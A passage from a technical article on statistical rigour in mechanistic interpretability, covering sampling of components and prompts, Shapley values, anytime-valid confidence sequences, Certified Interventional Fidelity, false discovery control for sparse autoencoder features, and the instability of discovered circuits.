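They saw a similar problem when they learned a separate correction for each attention head from earlier prompts and again chose which heads to patch by the size of the estimates. This reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual task but raised it by 52% on the Mary and John task in one model. They consider the increase consistent with selection bias.

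The median works well for individual neurons because a few extreme errors barely affect it, but it would be a poor way to estimate the total, since those errors can make up much of the sum. The laboratory could use the same 64 random patches to calculate the mean error and an interval for the total, but this could also miss the extreme errors. In a small test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error. Most random samples would miss such components, and the interval would then be too narrow, as it was for the "legal contracts" label.

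A laboratory can sensibly patch every component that seems likely to have a large error and sample only the rest. This works as long as it can tell which ones those are. A saturated attention head can have a tiny estimate and a large error, so even an interval for the total depends partly on the laboratory not having missed an important component.

### Sampling components and prompts together

To generalise to other prompts, the laboratory has to sample prompt pairs as well as components. Survey statisticians do something similar when they sample schools and then pupils within each school, which they call two-stage sampling. If the laboratory draws *n* components and patches each one on its own random set of *m* prompt pairs, the variance of the estimated average effect is approximately

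$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) \approx \frac{S_b^2}{n} + \frac{S_w^2}{nm}$$

Here *S*<sub>b</sub> is the standard deviation of the components' average effects, and *S*<sub>w</sub> is the typical standard deviation of one component's effect across prompt pairs. Using more pairs per component reduces only the second term, so for a fixed number of patches, *nm*, it is best to measure as many components as possible, with one pair each.

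Many researchers instead patch all their components on the same few prompt pairs, which lets them reuse the clean and corrupted runs. But if a pair happens to produce unusually large effects, it does so for many components at once. Suppose each effect is the sum of an overall average, a part that depends on the component (standard deviation 1), a part that depends on the prompt pair (standard deviation 0.5), and a remainder (standard deviation 2). Then 10,000 patches give the following results.

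| Design | Forward passes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 components, all on the same 10 pairs | 10,020 | 0.162 |
| 200 components, all on the same 50 pairs | 10,100 | 0.102 |
| 10,000 components, each on its own pair | 30,000 | 0.023 |

In the first design, the choice of prompt pairs accounts for 95% of the variance, so patching more components would hardly help. Using a new pair for every patch takes three times as many forward passes but cuts the standard error by more than three quarters compared with either alternative.

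But one pair per component is not enough for every purpose. Suppose the laboratory wants to know what share of components have an average effect larger than 0.5 in either direction. If no component has any average effect, but each one's effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 2, an average over 16 pairs has a standard error of 0.5. About 32% of the components would seem to pass the threshold. Patching more components would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. The laboratory would need more pairs per component. It would also need more pairs to rank individual components or connections, because their scores can change from one set of prompts to another.

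### Shapley values

Patching one component at a time can give misleading results when components can substitute for each other. Suppose either of two attention heads is enough for a task, so the model scores 1 with at least one of them and 0 with neither. Removing either head alone leaves the score at 1, so both seem unimportant.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, divides the credit differently. It averages a component's contribution over all the subsets of other components that might be present:

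$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}$$

where *V*(*S*) is the model's performance with only the components in *S* intact. Equivalently, a researcher adds the components in a random order and records how much performance changes when component *i* joins. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. In the example, whichever head comes first gets all the credit, so each has a value of 0.5. The values of all the components always add up to the performance of the full model, measured relative to a model with every component removed.

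There are far too many orders to try them all, but a random sample of orders gives an unbiased estimate. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) used this method to find the most important of 17,216 filters (components that detect visual patterns) in Inception-v3, an image classifier. Removing the top 10 filters reduced the classifier's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference, so a random sample of filters would probably have missed the important ones.

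Two shortcuts made the calculation feasible. First, the researchers removed filters from the full network in a random order and stopped once its performance fell below a threshold, treating the contributions of the remaining filters as zero. Second, they kept a confidence interval for each filter and continued sampling only those whose intervals included the 100th-largest estimate, since the others were clearly in or out of the top 100. In a smaller network, the second shortcut cut the number of samples for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000.

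The intervals came from an empirical Bernstein bound, which is similar to Hoeffding's but uses the observed variance, so it gives narrower intervals when results vary little. It covers the random error from sampling orders, but not the bias from treating some contributions as zero. The standard bound also applies only to one quantity at a sample size fixed in advance, so checking thousands of filters after every round requires wider intervals for the error rate to hold for the whole top 100.

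*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same rule for deciding which neurons to keep sampling, but bases its intervals on the normal approximation. These intervals are usually narrower, but less reliable when a neuron matters only in a few rare combinations.

Shapley sampling is better than single patches at revealing backup components, but it doesn't scale nearly as well. Without shortcuts, evaluating one random order of *N* components takes about *N* runs of the model, so one order for the 2.7 billion neuron positions in Chinchilla would take about as many runs as patching each position once.

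Researchers also use random subsets to study training data. Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and others introduced in 2022, are regressions that predict a model's output on a given input based on which examples were in its training set. To fit one, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, much as Shah and colleagues remove random subsets of components. Both methods assume that effects roughly add up, but each observation for a datamodel requires training a model instead of running one, which makes datamodels impractical for very large models.

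## Computing the interval and deciding when to stop

Once the laboratory has a sample and an estimate, it must choose a formula for the interval and a rule for when to stop collecting data. The formula matters most when the sample is small or the rate is close to 0% or 100%. Such rates are common in interpretability because a circuit worth reporting usually matches the full model on nearly every prompt.

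### Intervals for a fixed sample size

Suppose the laboratory runs a circuit alone and checks whether it gives the same answer as the full model. The table shows the 95% intervals that five methods give for the agreement rate.

| Method | Agrees on 20 of 20 prompts | Agrees on 95 of 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% | 90.7% to 99.3% |
| Bootstrap | 100% to 100% | 90% to 99% |
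| Wilson | 83.9% to 100% | 88.8% to 97.8% |
| Exact binomial | 83.2% to 100% | 88.7% to 98.4% |
| Hoeffding | 69.6% to 100% | 81.4% to 100% |

The normal approximation gives an interval that extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, with the standard error calculated from the sample. The bootstrap draws thousands of new samples from the observed scores, with repeats allowed, and reports the range of the middle 95% of their averages. If the circuit agreed on all 20 prompts, the scores are all the same, so every new sample is identical. Both methods then give an interval of zero width, even though 20 prompts can't prove perfect agreement.

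Wilson's interval also uses a bell curve, but it calculates a separate standard error for each candidate rate. If the true rate were 80%, the standard error for 20 prompts would be 8.9 points and a result of 100% would be 2.2 standard errors away, so the interval excludes 80%. If the true rate were 90%, the result would be only 1.5 standard errors away, so the interval includes 90%. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its lower limit is 83.2% because, at that rate, the chance of 20 agreements out of 20 would be 2.5%.

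Wilson's method and the exact method both require scores of 0 or 1. Hoeffding's method does not, but its interval's width depends only on the number of draws, so 20 identical scores give an interval as wide as ten 0s and ten 1s.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small benchmarks for models whose true accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. The standard correction for clustered questions didn't fix this in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. They consider the exact interval valid but usually wider than necessary.

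The shortfall is much larger for rare failures. If a circuit fails on 1% of prompts, a sample of 100 contains no failures 37% of the time, and the normal and bootstrap intervals then exclude the true rate. The normal interval therefore covers the true rate only about 63% of the time. Skewed continuous scores cause the same problem, for example when a component has a large effect on one prompt in a hundred and almost none on the rest.

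The choice of method hardly matters for large samples and moderate rates. If 458 of the laboratory's 738 pairs score 1, the first four methods give an interval of about 58.5% to 65.5%, and Hoeffding's gives 57.1% to 67.1%.

### Why repeated checks break the guarantee

All five methods assume a sample size fixed in advance, but researchers often look at the results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear. Each look gives the interval another chance to miss the true value. With 95% normal intervals at equally spaced sample sizes, the chance of at least one miss is about 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. A researcher who kept collecting data and checking forever would eventually get an interval that misses the true value. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) shows this increase in 10,000 simulated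 series of 100,000 draws each.

Stopping at a favourable moment also biases the estimate. Suppose a patch changes the answer on half of all prompts. A researcher tests one prompt, stops if the answer changes, and otherwise tests one more. The estimate is 100% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 0% a quarter of the time, so it averages 62.5% rather than the true 50%.

### Spreading the error over every sample size

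A confidence sequence is a series of intervals *C*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub>, … that all contain the true value together with a stated probability:

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n \ge 1) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Because the guarantee covers every sample size at once, it covers whichever one the researcher stops at, for whatever reason. The researcher can also resume sampling later. (The estimate itself can still be biased by the stopping rule, so the interval is the safer thing to report.)

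The simplest way to build one is to divide the total error *δ* among the sample sizes. Asiaee gives sample size *n* the share

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

The sum of 1/*n*² over all *n* is π²/6, so the shares add up to *δ*. The chance that any interval misses is at most the sum of their separate chances, so a Hoeffding interval with error *δ*<sub>n</sub> at each sample size gives a valid sequence. Its half-width is

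$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

At *n* = 5,000 and 95% confidence, the half-width is 0.046, compared with 0.019 for a single Hoeffding interval. The interval is wider than necessary because it treats a miss at 5,000 draws and a miss at 5,001 as separate risks, although they nearly always happen together. A formula from Howard and colleagues accounts for this overlap and gives 0.030 for the same sample. Their best sequences stay within twice the width of the ordinary normal interval across a 100,000-fold range of sample sizes.

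### Betting against a candidate value

The half-widths above don't depend on how much the scores vary, so they are wider than necessary for a circuit that scores close to 100% on every prompt. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) solves this problem with an imaginary gambling game.

For each candidate value *m* of the true mean, a player starts with a capital of 1 and bets on whether the next score *B*<sub>t</sub> will be above or below *m*. After *n* scores, the capital is

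$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \bigl(1 + \lambda_t (B_t - m)\bigr)$$

The bet *λ*<sub>t</sub> is positive if the player expects a score above *m* and negative if they expect one below it. It can depend on earlier scores but not on the next one. If the true mean is *m*, then *B*<sub>t</sub> − *m* averages zero, so no betting strategy makes money on average. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the true mean is not *m*.

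Under Ville's inequality (1939), if *m* is the true mean, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/*δ* is at most *δ*. For *δ* = 0.05, suppose each player quits on reaching 20. The average final capital in a fair game can't exceed 1, and capital never falls below zero. At most 5% of players can therefore reach 20, because a larger share would by itself bring the average above 1. The 95% confidence sequence consists of every *m* against which the capital has not yet reached 20.

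Suppose a circuit agrees with the model on three prompts, fails on the fourth, and agrees on the next seven. With a constant bet of 1, each agreement multiplies the capital against *m* = 0.5 by 1.5, and the failure multiplies it by 0.5. The multipliers against *m* = 0.9 are 1.1 and 0.1.

| Prompt | Score | Capital against 0.5 | Capital against 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.21 |
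| 3 | 1 | 3.38 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.69 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.53 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1 | 19.2 | 0.24 |
| 11 | 1 | 28.8 | 0.26 |

After the eleventh prompt, the laboratory can rule out an agreement rate of 50%, but not one of 90%. It could have checked after every prompt without affecting the error rate.

If the scores are consistently close to 1, the player rarely loses and the capital grows quickly, so betting gives narrow intervals when variance is low. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also adapt the game to drawing without repeats from a finite list, such as the laboratory's file. The resulting intervals are narrower than Bardenet and Maillard's.

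### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee applied these tools to interpretability in Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), a method published at the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. As before, CIF estimates the average score over the declared prompts and the declared distribution *Π* of interventions. The score must lie between 0 and 1, and it can measure a patch's recovery or the disagreement between a network and a simplified version of it. A researcher "certifies" a claim such as "fidelity is at least 90%" when the lower end of the confidence sequence passes 90%.

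CIF also lets the researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures. At step *t*, the researcher draws from a mixture

$$q_t = (1 - \alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde{q}_t$$

where *q̃*<sub>t</sub> is any distribution based on earlier results. The importance weights *w*<sub>t</sub> = *Π*/*q*<sub>t</sub> keep the estimand unchanged, and mixing in *Π* limits them to 1/(1 − *α*), or 1.43 at *α* = 0.3. The betting game needs values between 0 and 1, so the researcher divides the weighted scores by this maximum and scales the interval back up at the end.

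The first test used a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Asiaee simplified a layer of 512 units in several ways, such as removing the units whose activations varied least or merging units. Each trial took two images and, in both the original and the simplified network, swapped each remaining unit's value from one image to the other with probability *p*. The score recorded whether the two networks then gave different answers. The table shows how many trials it took to certify 90% fidelity at *p* = 0.1, with 95% confidence and no adaptive sampling.

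| Simplified network | Estimated fidelity | Betting | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 100% | 64 | 889 |
| 256 units, least variable removed | 99.0% | 64 | 1,141 |
| 256 units, others merged | 98.4% | 93 | 1,219 |
| 256 units, others removed at random | 95.4% | 249 | 3,549 |
| 128 units, least variable removed | 91.7% | 4,725 | over 10,000 |

Betting certified the second network in 64 trials, compared with 1,141 for Hoeffding's method. But it also took 64 trials when nothing was missing from the network and disagreement was impossible. This minimum comes from the betting strategy, which keeps *λ* between −0.5 and 0.5. To certify 90% fidelity, the capital against a 10% disagreement rate has to reach 20. With no disagreements, each full-sized bet multiplies the capital by 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05. The first bets are smaller, so the capital reaches 20 on the 64th trial. A researcher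 who fixed the sample size in advance would need only 29 trials, all without disagreement, because 0.9<sup>29</sup> is just under 5%.

A true value close to the threshold requires more trials. In the last row, showing that 91.7% is above 90% took about 70 times as many trials as showing that 99% is.

The second test measured how much of the Mary and John behaviour various circuits restore in GPT-2 Small. The 13-head circuit had an estimated recovery of 97.2%. Betting certified at least 90% in 102 trials, compared with 1,875 for Hoeffding's method, and at least 95% in 357 trials, which Hoeffding's method couldn't do within 2,000. After 2,000 trials, the betting intervals had half-widths of about 0.005, compared with 0.070 for Hoeffding's. (Asiaee measures cost in forward passes, but each of these trials needs a clean, a corrupted and a patched run.)

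A circuit of only three heads took 110 trials to certify at 90%, close to the 102 for the thirteen-head circuit. We can infer little from this about which circuit is better, because the cap on bets limits how fast any circuit can pass. The difference is clearer at the 95% threshold, where the three-head circuit took 840 trials and the thirteen-head circuit took 357.

Asiaee also checked how often the intervals contain the true value, using 500 runs per setting. In the hardest test, the researcher looked at the interval after every ten trials and stopped as soon as it excluded a value chosen beforehand. The betting intervals then contained the true value in 99.2% of runs at the nominal 99% level, 96.6% at 95%, and 93.0% at 90%. All three are above target, although 500 runs can't rule out a small shortfall at the 99% level. The Hoeffding sequences contained the true value in every run, so they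 were wider than necessary.

### How the intervention changes the answer

The certified figures depend heavily on how severe the interventions are. The 256-unit network's fidelity fell from 99.0% at *p* = 0.1 to 68.9% at *p* = 0.5, where no simplified network came close to 90%.

Asiaee then compared three ways of scoring disagreement. When *p* was 0.2 or less, all three gave fidelities between 94% and 99%, with overlapping intervals. At *p* = 0.5, counting different answers gave a fidelity of 67.4%, while a clipped measure of the difference between the two networks' output probabilities gave 57.8%, and the intervals did not overlap. The recommended practice is therefore to state the prompt distribution, the intervention distribution and the score, and to repeat the test with both mild and severe interventions.

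### Adaptive sampling can slow certification

Directing trials towards likely failures gave mostly disappointing results. Asiaee compared independent sampling from *Π* with two adaptive samplers. The fixed sampler favoured units with large weights into the next layer, and the learning sampler updated its choices after every 100 trials to favour units involved in earlier failures. The table shows the median number of trials over five runs.

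| Task | Independent | Fixed | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that a poor network is below 70% | 88 | 201 | 118 |
| Show that a good network is at least 90% | 1,217 | 1,708 | 3,800 |

Independent sampling had the lowest median on both tasks. On the first task, however, the learning sampler finished sooner in three of the five matched runs, so it is hard to tell which is faster. The test was also too short to reveal much about the effect of learning, since a run that stops at 118 trials includes only 18 after the first update. On the second task, independent sampling was faster than either adaptive method, though the learning sampler's runs varied widely.

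Part of the slowdown comes from the weights. At *α* = 0.3, dividing by the maximum weight turns a 10% disagreement rate into 7%, so each full-sized bet multiplies the capital by at most 1.035. Even a perfect network would then need about 90 trials instead of 64. In a separate test with a fixed sampler, the median number of trials rose from 64 with no adaptive sampling to 121 at *α* = 0.3 and 255 at *α* = 0.7.

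Researchers who evaluate models' answers have reached a similar view. According to an analysis cited in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), uniform sampling may be competitive with choosing items actively. Others hope to gain more from adaptive methods. *CELEUS* (2026) combines a surrogate model's predictions with betting-based intervals, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets an auditor search for failing subgroups without naming them in advance. Independent sampling is the sensible default for a laboratory that wants to certify a circuit, while adaptive sampling makes more sense for finding failures to study.

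### Limits of the method

The GPT-2 results use clipped recovery scores, so their guarantee doesn't cover the unclipped average. Asiaee argues that clipping is often acceptable because extreme values can come from interventions that push the network into unnatural states. To avoid clipping, a researcher can use the method in *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021), which doesn't require bounded scores. Its guarantee is approximate and improves as the sample grows, so it is least reliable for small, skewed samples.

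CIF adapts only the interventions and always draws prompts independently from the declared distribution. If a circuit fails on one unusual kind of prompt, the adaptive sampler cannot draw that kind more often. The same weighting would work for prompts in principle, but Asiaee did not test it.

The largest model in the study, GPT-2 Small, has about 124 million parameters. The number of trials depends on the scores, not the size of the network, so 102 trials would be just as informative for a model a thousand times larger if the scores were similar. It is unknown whether circuits in much larger models would score as consistently.

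### Comparing two explanations

A laboratory that wants to know which of two circuits is more faithful should test both on the same prompts and interventions. Suppose circuit A agrees with the model on 900 of 1,000 prompts and circuit B on 870. If the laboratory tested them on separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference would be 3.0 ± 2.8 percentage points. If it used the same prompts, and A alone agreed with the model on 40 of them and B alone on 10, the interval would be 3.0 ± 1.4 points, because the 950 prompts on which the circuits did equally well would no longer add noise.

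The same differences can be used to compute a confidence sequence once they are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. When Asiaee compared merging units with removing them at random, the disagreement rates differed by 3.3 percentage points. The interval's half-width was 6.7 points with Hoeffding's method and 1.6 with betting, so only the betting interval excluded zero.

### Scanning many components

A 95% interval can be wrong one time in twenty, so a scan of 100,000 components that have no effect would produce about 5,000 false findings. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false finding in the whole scan to at most 5% by dividing the permitted error by the number of components *K*. With Hoeffding's formula and a 5-point margin, each of the 100,000 components would need 3,041 draws instead of 738. With betting, the capital would need to reach 2 million instead of 20.

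Researchers looking for candidates to study can usually accept a few mistakes, so they can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected components that are false findings. For a target rate *α*, the standard method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *kα*/*K*, and selects the first *k* components. Its guarantee requires p-values that are independent or positively related in a certain way, which is hard to check for components of one network measured on the same prompts.

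Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, remove this requirement. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when there is no effect. The capital in a betting game is an e-value, even if the player chose when to stop. By contrast, an ordinary p-value loses its guarantee when the stopping time depends on the results, as *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains. The method, called e-BH, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and selects the first *k*, where *k* is the largest number for which

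$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{K}{k\alpha}$$

Suppose five features have e-values of 60, 30, 18, 4 and 0.5, and the target rate is 10%. The thresholds are 50, 25, 16.7, 12.5 and 10, so e-BH selects the first three. Bonferroni requires at least 50 for every feature, so it selects only the first.

The proof is short. Every selected e-value is at least *K*/(*kα*), so each false finding's contribution to the false share, 1/*k*, is at most *αe*<sub>i</sub>/*K*. If *K*<sub>0</sub> features have no effect, then

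$$\text{false discovery rate} \le \frac{\alpha}{K} \sum_{i \text{ with no effect}} \mathbb{E}[e_i] \le \frac{\alpha K_0}{K}$$

*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) notes that this holds for any e-values, however they depend on each other. This generality reduces power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH often makes far fewer false discoveries than the target allows, so it also misses real effects. Asiaee used Bonferroni but names e-values as the next step.

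### Applications to sparse autoencoder features

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) looked for features related to sentiment in Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. It kept the 512 most active of 32,768 features and gave each a "knockoff", a synthetic copy with similar correlations to the other features but no connection to the sentiment label. A feature counts as a discovery if it predicts the label better than its knockoff by a wide enough margin. Irrelevant features should do worse than their knockoffs as often as they do better, so the number that do worse by that margin indicates how many discoveries are false. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 features.

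Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but failing to select a feature does not show that it is irrelevant. The error rate also depends on modelling the activations with a bell curve, which poorly fits features that are often exactly zero. For example, one of the top ten discoveries was active on only 5% of sentences.

This method also tests only whether a feature's activation is associated with the label. A false discovery guarantee for that association doesn't carry over to the effect of changing the feature. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to select features in four models from activations alone. The estimated effect of steering the model along a feature was typically only 3% to 5% of what a regression on its activation implied. When they deleted single features,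 the regression predicted the direction of the change correctly in 17% to 35% of cases, counting a prediction of no change as wrong, while a gradient-based estimate was right in 91% to 97%.

Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* tests the interventions directly. The method compares runs with and without each feature, turns the results into a betting-style e-value, and applies e-BH across features. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, it selected 6 of 89 candidates at a target false discovery rate of 5%, and five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task. Gaussian knockoffs selected none from the same data. This is the closest match so far to what a laboratory would need for a scan, but it was tested on only 89 features in a small model.

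The largest study in this group, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), analysed 3.9 million features from six models and studied those that respond to a single token. Deleting such a feature lowered the model's score for that token in 178 of 208 layer conditions, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. These findings concern layers, so they don't certify individual features. They also don't imply large effects, since in one family of autoencoders the token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time.

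With enough data, even a tiny effect becomes statistically significant. Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, prove that as a sample grows, tests for a nonzero effect eventually flag every feature that overlaps even slightly with the true one, even with a Bonferroni correction. They propose selecting the feature with the strongest effect, dividing the data into strata by its value, and testing the remaining features within those strata. This removes features that respond only because they overlap with the first. A laboratory can also test whether each effect exceeds a size that matters, such as a 5-point change in the answer rate. With this test, more data makes it easier to dismiss a feature with a 1-point effect.

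## Finding and testing circuits from a sample of prompts

An interval for a circuit's faithfulness assumes a fixed circuit. But researchers usually use a sample of prompts to choose the circuit too, and a different sample might have led them to a different circuit.

Most automated methods score every connection in the network on each prompt pair, often by attribution patching, then average each connection's scores over all pairs. They keep the connections with the largest averages, either all those above a threshold or a fixed number.

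The last step can turn a tiny change in the averages into a visible change in the circuit. Suppose a laboratory scores five connections on two random samples of prompts and keeps the top three each time.

| Connection | Average score, first sample | Average score, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.910 |
| B | 0.420 | 0.400 |
| C | 0.121 | 0.117 |
| D | 0.118 | 0.122 |
| E | 0.030 | 0.030 |

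The first sample gives the circuit A, B, C and the second gives A, B, D. No average moved by more than 0.02, but the two circuits share only two of the four connections that appear in either. This share is the Jaccard index, the usual measure of overlap between circuits with sets of connections *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub>:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Here it is 0.5. A researcher who only wants a small circuit that reproduces the behaviour loses almost nothing by keeping C instead of D, but the next sample may contradict a claim that the model uses C and not D.

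Two circuits of equal size that have 80% of their connections in common score only 0.67 (0.8 / 1.2) on the index. Scores also depend on circuit size, because larger circuits overlap more by chance. Two random circuits that each keep 80% of a network's connections would also score about 0.67, while two that each keep 1% would score about 0.005.

### How much circuits change

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured this instability in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They used the Mary and John task and two others. In the subject–verb agreement task, the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. In the greater-than task, it must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.

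They first measured how much each connection's score in GPT-2 Small varied across prompts, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the size of their average. This ratio was often close to 0.5 with exact patching and often above 1 with attribution patching.

They then made 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset, found a circuit from each, and compared the circuits in pairs. The scoring method was EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. They repeated this with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. The circuit error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

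| What changed | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resample | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting overlap across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean overlap is above 0.8, and none of these averages is that high.

Changing the method had an even larger effect in some cases. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven combinations of settings each produced a circuit, and one circuit's overlap with the most central of the seven was only 0.086. Yet six of the seven circuits had nearly the same error, 19% or 20%. Varying many settings at once in GPT-2 Small produced circuits that together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections, and only seven connections appeared in more than 80% of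 the circuits. Changing the amount of noise used to corrupt the prompts also changed which connections seemed important.

The plain-language summary of *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* concludes that two researchers studying the same model and task "could easily reach completely different conclusions". The results do show that a single circuit reported without a measure of stability is weak evidence about which connections matter, but the averages are hard to interpret.

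The published average for paraphrased prompts leaves out the agreement task, which inflates the other two averages because GPT-2 Small's circuit for it had a single connection and so an overlap of 1. On the five combinations of model and task that all three conditions share, mean overlap was 0.43 for bootstrap resamples, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, so the like-for-like gap is wider than the published one.

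Other circuits were so small that replacing one connection lowers the overlap sharply. On the Mary and John task, the standard method found circuits of seven connections in both Llama models. Replacing one of the seven lowers the overlap to 6/8, or 0.75, and replacing two lowers it to 5/9, or 0.56. A circuit needs at least nine connections for the overlap to stay at 0.8 or above after one is replaced.

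On the Mary and John task, the bootstrap circuits had errors of 66% and 69% in the two Llama models, but the same method had almost identical errors, 65% and 69%, without any resampling. This suggests that small changes in the data didn't cause the high error, although Méloux and colleagues also take it as a sign that circuits don't generalise to such changes. On newly generated datasets, the errors were 15% and 22%, so the original and new datasets probably differed in some other way, which could also account for part of the gap in overlap. A circuit that disagrees with the model on two thirds of prompts is a poor circuit to begin with, so its instability is weak evidence about the stability of good ones.

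### Why noisy scores can have stable averages

Averages can be reliable even when scores vary between prompts, because the standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by √*n*. With a coefficient of variation of 1 and 1,000 independent prompts, the standard error is 1/√1,000, or about 3% of the average. For exact scores, with a coefficient of 0.5, it is under 2%. The coefficient is also very large for any connection whose average is close to zero, but discovery methods discard most of those connections.

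A circuit is unstable when many connections have averages close together near the cutoff. Suppose two connections have true averages of 0.100 and 0.098, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts and unrelated errors. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 0.0045, more than twice the true gap, so about a third of samples would rank them in the wrong order. Reducing that to one in forty would take about 19,000 prompts. The laboratory could run that many, but it would gain very little because the two connections are almost equally important. Reporting an interval for each average and marking the connections near the cutoff as undecided would be more useful.

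Bootstrap resampling is a reasonable way to estimate such intervals, but it adds no new data. A resample leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats some of the others. If the original prompts are independent random draws, the spread of averages across resamples is a good estimate of the spread across fresh samples of the same size. But if the original list has 15 templates, every resample draws only from those 15, so resampling can't show how a sixteenth would change the circuit. For a claim about sentences in general, the laboratory should resample whole templates.

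In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) came closer to drawing fresh samples. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four samples of 1,000 without replacement and compared the resulting circuits. They also changed the scoring method. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in a connection's value, while their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step and adds the results. If a connection's value rises by 3 while the gradient is 1, then by 1 while the gradient is 0.2, EAP-IG gives 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and CEAP gives (3 × 1) + (1 × 0.2) = 3.2.

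Circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG and were similarly faithful. Some of the instability therefore comes from the scoring method, and better scoring can reduce it.

### Different templates, different circuits

Better scoring did not stop circuits from changing with the prompt's wording. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The circuits formed two groups according to the prompt's template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Wu and colleagues also found template-dependent circuits on the Mary and John and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

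This does not necessarily contradict the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found with paraphrased prompts, because they compared circuits from whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits from single prompts. Two datasets with a similar mix of templates can have similar averages even if every template has its own circuit.

In survey terms, the templates are strata with very different means. An average over all of them depends on the mix of templates, so a different mix could move other connections above the cutoff. The laboratory can avoid this by finding one circuit per template and reporting how much the circuits overlap. If they barely overlap, the pooled circuit might not describe what the model does on any single template.

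Training models to have fewer active parameters did not solve the problem. In a set of these sparse models, Wu and colleagues found more overlap between the circuits for different templates of the same task. But for one task, overlap with the circuits for unrelated tasks grew by about as much.

### Different connections, same behaviour

Two circuits whose connections overlap little may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model sees a sequence of tokens such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They used tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a control set with a natural mixture of frequencies. They ran each of these five token sets three times in each of five Pythia models, and found 75 circuits.

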